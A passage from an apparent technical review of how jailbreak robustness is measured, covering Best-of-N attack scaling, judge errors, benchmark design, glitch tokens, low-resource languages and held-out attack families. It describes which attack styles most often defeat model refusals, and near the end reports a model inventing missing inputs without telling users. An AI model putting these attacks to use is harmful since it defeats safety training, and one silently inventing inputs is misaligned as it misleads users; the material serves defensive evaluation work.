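A power law with a fixed exponent may itself be only an approximation. In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposed a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a particle stays in a trap until random motion carries it over a barrier. Here the trap stands for safe answers. The chance that one answer to variation $a$ of request $i$ is harmful is

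$$p_{i,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_i-\eta_{i,a}/T}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the request's barrier, $\eta_{i,a}$ is an extra barrier that depends on the variation, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. With $\alpha_i = 2$ and $T = 1$, a variation with an extra barrier of 1 succeeds about 5% of the time, and one with an extra barrier of 4 succeeds about 0.25% of the time.

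Biroli assumes that the $\alpha_i$ follow a bell curve across requests. The extra barriers for any one request follow an exponential distribution, in which larger values are rarer, and their typical size differs between requests. Five numbers then describe a language model: the average and spread for each kind of barrier, and the correlation between the two.

The trap model separates new variations of a request from new answers to the same variation. With $N$ variations and $M$ answers to each, the chance that every answer is harmless is

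$$\left[\,\big\langle(1-p_{i,a})^M\big\rangle_a\,\right]^N$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over variations. Suppose one variation in a hundred always works and the rest never do. A hundred new variations succeed with probability 63.4%, but a hundred answers to one randomly chosen variation succeed with probability 1%. If every variation instead has a 1% chance, both approaches reach 63.4%. Biroli's fits for two Qwen2.5 models fall in between, with extra answers to the same variation worth clearly less than new variations after roughly six to nine answers.

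The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 400 harmful requests. Most variations added random noise to the token embeddings, which requires access to the weights. A smaller test with random character changes gave different barrier sizes but the same general pattern. For the two Qwen2.5 models, Biroli also ran 10,000 variations of every request, with one answer per variation.

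For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at around 30 variations to 0.89 at around 3,000. Doubling the number of variations therefore removed about 20% of the surviving requests at around 30 variations and 46% at around 3,000. In the trap model, the exponent rises because the number of requests falls faster than a power law as $p$ approaches 0.

A power law only has to hold for large $N$, so some early drift doesn't count against it, and forecasts are a better test. Biroli fitted the trap model to the first 100 variations and predicted the surviving share of requests up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. But the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted. The result therefore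 supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that forecasting requires fewer answers. The drift may also be small in other models, since a fixed exponent described Claude 3.5 Sonnet very well between 100 and 10,000 tries.

### The late exponential turn

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) describes a change from a power law to exponential growth and attributes it to the strength of the attack prompt. Biroli argues that a finite test set can produce the same change. Suppose the hardest of 400 requests has a probability $p = 0.01$ of succeeding on each try. After 1,000 tries, even that request has almost certainly succeeded, and the average failure rate is falling exponentially towards zero. If the set also contained one request with $p = 0.0001$, there would be a 90% chance that all 1,000 tries at it had failed, which would hold the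 average failure rate at about 0.2%.

Biroli tested this explanation on random subsets of the requests and found that the turn came later in larger subsets, as expected if the explanation is right. The two accounts may each be right in different cases, because a strong enough attack prompt could raise every request's chance of success well above zero, which would remove the slow tail.

Judge errors also affect when the turn appears. Under Biroli's main judge, the turn came at about 110 variations for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Based on a human check of 500 answers, only an estimated 14% of this judge's "harmful" verdicts were correct. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that this judge alone flagged were harmful. Most of the apparent successes that brought the curve down were therefore false alarms.

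A stricter judge was right 79% of the time when it labelled a response harmful. Under this judge, five of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 variations, and the trap model puts the turning point at about 20,000. The exponent still drifted, so the evidence against a fixed power law is stronger than the evidence for any particular turning point.

All of this evidence comes from medium-sized open models, and Biroli tested only two of them with 10,000 variations. Biroli did not test frontier models because of the cost and the providers' terms of service. The barrier sizes should not be assumed to apply to frontier models, and it is unknown whether the general pattern holds for them.

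### Plain repetition as the control

A high Best-of-N success rate may come from the number of tries alone, as did the 83% rate against Llama 2 with unaltered requests. To determine whether it does, testers can send the unchanged request the same number of times, with the same settings and judge, and compare the two rates.

Hughes and colleagues compared Best-of-N with plain repetition, using 500 tries at a temperature of 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Best-of-N reached a success rate of 24%, about 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition, which implies about 7% for plain repetition. The published ratios for the other two models imply about 57% against 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% against 19% for GPT-4o. (The paper's text appears to swap these two models, so these figures follow its cost table.) The random changes clearly raised the success rate on all three models.

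Tests at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness in the answers, support this. Repeating the unchanged request then brought almost no further successes, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Best-of-N still worked, though its success rate over 10,000 tries was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at a temperature of 1, depending on the model.

Variety alone cannot explain the gain, although Hughes and colleagues attribute it to the variety that random changes add to the input. If every try uses a new variation, the chance that all $N$ tries fail depends only on the average success probability across the request's variations. Changing the requests beat plain repetition, so the models must have refused the altered versions of some requests less reliably, on average, than the originals.

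Hughes and colleagues also sent successful variations another 100 times each. These worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some variations are probably much more effective than others, so their conclusion that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding reliable patterns seems only partly right. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, about five in six of the requests that eventually succeeded took more than 50 tries. If all variations of a request were equally effective, most of these requests would have a chance of no more than a few percent per try, and the resent variations would be unlikely to average 15%.

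Biroli's measurements inside one Qwen model support the same conclusion. A simple statistical fit using the model's internal activity after it had read a variation, but before it wrote an answer, explained 69% of the differences in success between variations of the same request. Sampling luck cannot account for the differences explained this way, because sampling had not yet begun.

The success of random changes suggests that models are under-optimised on misspelt and oddly capitalised requests that they can still read. This fits Li, Liu and Wu's finding that three safety datasets lacked the fragments that altered words split into. But the attack is a poor way to locate the gap precisely, because Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished successful variations from failures. A more direct test would be to train a model to refuse misspelt harmful requests and see whether Best-of-N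 loses its advantage over repeating the request unchanged.

### Comparisons at different numbers of tries

A success rate measured on one try cannot rank models for an attacker who can retry. A model that always answers 5 out of 100 harmful requests and never answers the rest has a one-try rate of 5%, five times that of a model with a 1% chance of answering any request on each try. After 100 tries per request, the first model's rate is still 5%, while the second's is 63.4%. Similarly, in the trap model, a wider spread of barriers around the same average makes a language model weaker against a few tries and stronger against very many.

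The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write additions to requests that defeat refusals. ADV-LLM did better against GPT-4.1-mini on one try, but random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the success rates were 93% for random changes and 75% for ADV-LLM.

Comparisons between attacks are less informative when one attack gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a method that chose the best of 392 answers and 0.31 for a gradient-based attack that had one try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so these figures do not show which method is better.

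To extrapolate from a short test, a tester needs the distribution of $p_i$, especially near zero, where the test reveals least. A request with $p = 0.001$ has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 tries, so at that point it usually looks the same as a request that can never succeed. But it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The Beta distribution and the trap model can fit the same short run but give different forecasts for 10,000 tries.

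The formula also assumes that earlier failures do not affect later tries. This is reasonable for a downloaded model, but a company may block an account that sends thousands of versions of the same harmful request. In that case, the 10,000-try rate overstates what one account can achieve, although an attacker with many accounts may still come close to it.

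## Designing robustness tests around training gaps

A benchmark fixes the requests, attacks and judge in advance so results for different models are comparable. Recent benchmark studies show what a fixed test can measure and how easily its details distort the result. Testing rare inputs requires additional tests, because a test made of ordinary requests will hardly ever include them.

### What a large benchmark measured

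The industry consortium MLCommons runs a jailbreak benchmark built from known attacks. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight open-weight models. They then sent versions of the same requests altered with eleven attacks, and a judge assessed one answer to each.

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain request | Unsafe answers, under attack | Change in points |
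|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
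| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The largest increases were in the hazards where the models had refused plain requests most reliably. This makes sense if the attacks mainly remove refusals, because a model that already answers a fifth of the plain requests has fewer refusals to remove.

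Sexual content was the only hazard for which the attacks lowered the rate of unsafe answers. Each rate for plain requests comes from 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 20.31% for sexual content is 39 unsafe answers. The rate under attack would correspond to 34, and a difference of five answers could easily be chance.

These rates do not estimate how often models misbehave with real users. From about 12,000 public test prompts, Maple and colleagues kept those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely, then favoured the ones that most of the twelve had handled safely. This selection left some refusals for the attacks to overcome, but it also partly determined the low rates for plain requests.

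Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer in a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, odd characters and small changes to the text produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely more often than plain requests. Models may still have gaps in handling these inputs despite the low rates. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests. Each altered request was also tried only once, whereas Hughes and colleagues often needed hundreds of tries with random misspellings.

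The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. At those rates, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 37.9%, yet every average in the table is below 23%. The judge must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark itself, at most about 19% of those given under attack. The human-labelled set, 859 answers to attacks on 15 requests, probably contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

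The error rate for the benchmark is unknown. Maple and colleagues say answers to attacks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests, so part of the 7.57-point rise may come from extra false alarms. They withheld each model's results by hazard because they could not yet give reliable margins of error.

### How well cheap tests predict expensive ones

Strong attacks take a lot of computing time, so a faster test that ranked models in the same order would be valuable. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, using 33 small open models and 300 harmful requests. Their strong attack combined six methods, took about 29 minutes per request on a data-centre GPU, and tried 727 prompts for each one. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the prompts worked.

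Three quick tests served as a comparison. Direct prompting sends the unaltered request and takes a single answer. Prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. An embedding attack uses the model's weights to adjust the vectors that represent the input, which don't have to correspond to real text. Direct prompting and prefilling took about one second per request, and the embedding attack about five.

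Direct prompting gave the best ranking across model families. Its rank correlation with the six-attack test was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Its Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.83. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 92% of model pairs, the six attacks more often broke the model that answered more plain requests.

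Direct prompting was much worse at predicting how often the attacks would succeed. Apart from models that the attacks broke almost every time, most models answered fewer than 5% of the plain requests, so their scores were too close together to show how vulnerable each one was. The embedding attack predicted success rates better, with a linear correlation of 0.87. It also ranked models better when the test had fewer than 50 requests, because robust models often answer none of the plain requests in such a small test.

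These results are useful for choosing which version of a model to test more thoroughly. They do not show that a model's results on plain English requests predict how it will respond to Zulu, Base64 or a glitch token. A model could rank first on plain English requests because its safety training concentrated on them. The models were small, and many were variants of the same Llama or Mistral model, so the correlations may be weaker for large models from different developers.

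### Noise from samples, settings and judges

Many published differences between models or attacks may be too small to trust. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that jailbreak test sets usually have 100 to 500 requests and that researchers often use only some of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires roughly 430 requests per model. Giving both models the same requests usually reduces that number.

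Beyer and colleagues also ran one gradient-based attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose.

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Default chat template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Chat template recommended by Meta, the developer | 77% |
| Meta's template, weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| Meta's template, no system message | 47% |

The attack and the underlying model were the same in every row. A researcher who used different templates to test two models could easily report an eight-point difference that had nothing to do with their safety training.

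The choice of judge also affects the results. On 5.27 million answers, two widely used judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Comparing models does not cancel out these errors, because the gap between the judges varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of answers in one set and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%.

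High accuracy can be misleading when few answers are harmful. The second set has 330 answers, 73 of them harmful, so a judge that called every answer safe would be right 78% of the time. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, 55 of them harmful, and missed 18 harmful ones. Its flags would therefore give a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, but only because the 30 false flags and 18 misses partly cancelled. In a set with very few harmful answers, nearly all of its flags would be false.

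The first set came from the same team as JADES, which could have favoured their judge. But JADES also won on the second set, which came from a competing judge's team, so any such advantage cannot explain its whole lead. Both sets contain only English answers to well-known attacks. Glitch tokens often produce broken or confused replies, and a judge that does well on ordinary answers may score these wrongly. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a judge by hand, for example on 100 answers, whenever the attack or defence is new.

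### Why ordinary text misses rare tokens

A larger sample and a better judge do not help with inputs that are missing from the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens among the 128,256 entries of Llama 3 8B. If a tester draws 1,000 entries uniformly at random, the sample will contain about four of the 556 on average. The tester would need about 384,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing one particular entry.

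Ordinary text is much worse for this purpose because nearly all of it consists of common tokens. If each of the 556 tokens occurred once per billion tokens of text, a test set of 1,000 prompts with 100 tokens each would contain an average of 0.06 occurrences of these tokens, and about 95% of such test sets would contain none.

The same tokens could still turn up often in a large product. If each appeared once per billion tokens, a service that processes 100 billion tokens a day would process them about 55,600 times daily in total. An attacker can also type one deliberately.

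Testing a targeted list takes far less work than testing a larger random sample. Covering every token on Land and Bartolo's list takes 556 tests.

Unusual formats raise the same difficulty, because a sample of everyday chat messages will contain few harmful requests in Morse code and few messages that consist only of a dividing line. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a set of test prompts by its coverage of risks, its diversity and its fidelity (how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages). They note that improving one often makes another worse. A high-fidelity set is right for estimating how often a product misbehaves in normal use, but it would exclude most inputs that expose a training gap.

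### Listing the gaps

Testing should therefore begin with a list of likely training gaps. Testers can look for candidate rare tokens in the tokeniser or the weights, and outsiders who have neither can use a related open model.

To find gaps in safety training, a developer can compare the languages, encodings and styles in the pre-training data with those in the examples used to train the model to refuse. If the pre-training data included plenty of Welsh and the refusal examples included none, Welsh should be near the top of the list of things to test. The comparison should also cover the form of the conversation, such as unfinished messages and unusual templates, because the stray space and the Opus 5 fault were unrelated to the topic of a request.

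Outsiders rarely have these records, but they can ask the model harmless questions in many languages and formats. Any language or format that the model reads well is a candidate for testing, since the model could also answer a harmful request in it. The two lists should stay separate because malfunctions and missed refusals are different faults.

### Cheap attacks and their controls

The tester can then try a fixed-rule attack on each gap, such as translating every harmful request into the same language. The tester also needs three sets of requests for comparison.

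| Requests to send | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, with as many tries as the attack | How much repetition achieves alone |
| Harmful requests with similar wording but without the suspect feature | Whether the wording caused the effect |
| Harmless requests in the unusual form | Whether the model can read the form |

The wording control depends on the gap. For a glitch token, it is the same text split into other tokens or, if the tester can only send text, an ordinary rare word. For a request translated into Welsh, it could be the same request translated back into English, which keeps any clumsy phrasing but removes the Welsh.

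Suppose that, within 50 tries each, 12% of plain requests, 14% of back-translated requests and 30% of Welsh requests get a harmful answer. Of the 30 points for Welsh, repeating the plain request would have produced 12 anyway, the clumsy phrasing adds about two, and the Welsh itself adds about 16. If the model also answers 95% of harmless Welsh questions correctly, it can read the language, so the other 70% of harmful Welsh requests probably failed because it refused them. If it answers only 20% correctly, many of them may have failed because it did not understand.

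These controls take little compute. With 200 harmful requests, 50 tries and three versions of each request, the tester needs 30,000 answers, plus a few hundred for the harmless questions. At the one second per answer that Beyer and colleagues report for direct prompting of small models, the run takes just over eight hours on one GPU. Their six compute-heavy attacks would take about 96 hours for the same 200 requests. Larger models, longer answers and judging the answers would all add time.

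The tester should record confused replies separately, as Wei and colleagues did, because a developer may want to fix their cause even if no harmful request succeeds.

### Holding out whole families of attack

If the developer uses the results to improve the model, the same attacks are no longer a fair test. Hu and colleagues warn that a model trained on a fixed list of unsafe examples may have memorised them, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer in general. The AlphaSteer experiment showed the same weakness with kinds of attack rather than individual examples.

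Developers should therefore leave some attack families out of training, with a clear rule for what counts as a family. A developer who trains a model on Base64 and tests it on ROT13 has held out only one encoding. MLCommons groups single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assigns each attack to the mechanism it mainly relies on. Holding out a whole category, such as every encoding, is a much harder test than holding out a few prompts.

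MLCommons also keeps its exact attacks secret so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the benchmark harder for other researchers to repeat, although Maple and colleagues offer authorised reviewers access to the details. The harmful requests, however, come from a public practice set, so some models may have seen them in training. MLCommons plans to switch to a private set.

Once the developer changes the model in response to results on a held-out family, that family is no longer a fair test and the developer needs a new one.

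### Reporting tries and repeating the tests

Testers should report attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, because the ranking of models can change as an attacker keeps trying. Not all developers publish these rates. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the document describing the model and its test results) gave scores for prompt injection but did not show how they changed with repeated attempts.

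The tests should also generate answers with the same randomness as the product. Beyer and colleagues note that most studies turn randomness off, which makes results easier to reproduce but can hide harmful answers that the product would sometimes give.

Any change to the model, tokeniser or template calls for new tests, because lists of rare tokens go out of date and even a missing system message can change the attack success rate considerably.

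A newer model may also do worse on one easy-to-run test even if it is better overall, and a single overall score would hide this. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but a minor regression in susceptibility to prefilled answers.

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in *n* tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

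$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With any higher failure rate, a clean run of this length would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A tester who sends one model the 24 requests for one MLCommons hazard and gets no harmful answer still cannot rule out a failure rate of 11%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.7/*n* for *n* requests.

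The formula holds only if the tests are independent. Sending ten requests 100 times each produces 1,000 answers but tests only ten different requests. If all the answers are safe, the upper limit on the share of new requests that would fail under the same treatment is about 26%, not 0.3%. The limit also rises if the judge misses harmful answers. If it misses 16.4% of them, 1,000 safe verdicts limit the true rate of harmful answers to about 0.36%.

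Most importantly, the limit applies only to inputs chosen the same way as the test inputs. In the earlier example, where each under-trained token occurs once per billion tokens, only about one 100-token prompt in 18,000 contains any of them. A model could fail on every prompt that contains one and still fail on only 0.006% of ordinary prompts. It would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 such prompts, and the 0.3% limit would be correct, but anyone who typed one of the tokens on purpose would make the model fail every time.

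Testing the complete list of 556 tokens removes part of this uncertainty, because the tester does not need to estimate how many of them fail with that prompt. Their behaviour with other prompts, or over more tries, is still uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

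### Whether baselines give false comfort

Testing only with fixed attacks could make a developer overconfident. Nasr and colleagues found that none of twelve defences was robust to adaptive attackers. Beyer and colleagues describe a defence that resisted attacks similar to those used in its training but remained vulnerable to a different kind.

This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of robustness, but the tests are still useful because a developer learns much more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose half of all models are robust, and that 95% of robust models pass a baseline attack test but only 40% of weak ones do. A pass then raises the chance that a model is robust from 50% to 70%, while a failure lowers it to 8%. A developer who learns that a simple translation defeats the model can fix that weakness before paying for a more expensive test.

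A pass would be weaker evidence of robustness if developers trained specifically against well-known baselines. If 90% of weak models learned to pass in this example, a pass would raise the probability that a model is robust only from 50% to 51%. The strong correlation between direct prompting and expensive attacks could also weaken once developers optimised for direct prompting. Held-out attack families reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because someone still chose those attacks in advance.

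It therefore makes sense to run the baselines first and try adaptive attacks once the model passes them. A developer who stops after the baselines should report which attacks the model resisted and for how many tries, rather than call it robust.

### What developers report about malformed and rare inputs

Developers' 2026 system cards address parts of this problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test with several thousand harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. This is broader than an English-only test, but all six are among the most widely used languages, where safety training is least likely to have gaps. Adding Welsh or Zulu would better test whether refusals carry over to less widely used languages.

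The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has two parts, on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Both concern attacks, but a model can also mishandle an odd message from someone who means no harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes occasional "glitchy" sequences, reported by people who tried the model before release, in which it often switched language for a while. Anthropic also used automated tools to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. In some, the model invented missing inputs or reinterpreted a problem that it thought contained a typo, without telling the user.

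Anthropic published the card on 24 July, three days before users reported that Opus 5 was continuing their unfinished messages. Inventing a missing input resembles the behaviour described in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, so the training episodes may have been an early sign of the same fault, though the resemblance alone does not prove it. The episodes do suggest a simple test, which is to cut messages off at many points and count how often the model asks for the rest. Anthropic evidently tracks something similar, since the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less likely than earlier ones to "hallucinate inputs".

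LatticeFlow AI's commercial test, *Malformed Inputs*, already covers many of these gaps. It uses six groups of difficult messages: empty or single-character messages, very long or truncated ones, stray symbols, mixed languages, requests buried in structured data, and gibberish. It measures how often the system returns no answer and how often a judge considers the answer sensible. For example, an assistant fails if it responds to random letters by asking for a booking reference. The company links the test to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults. Its description of the test gives no results for particular models.

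Of the inputs in this test, the truncated messages are the most similar to those that exposed the Opus 5 fault. But the gibberish would probably miss under-trained tokens, because the tokenizer splits random letters into common fragments. A tester would have to add those tokens from a list.
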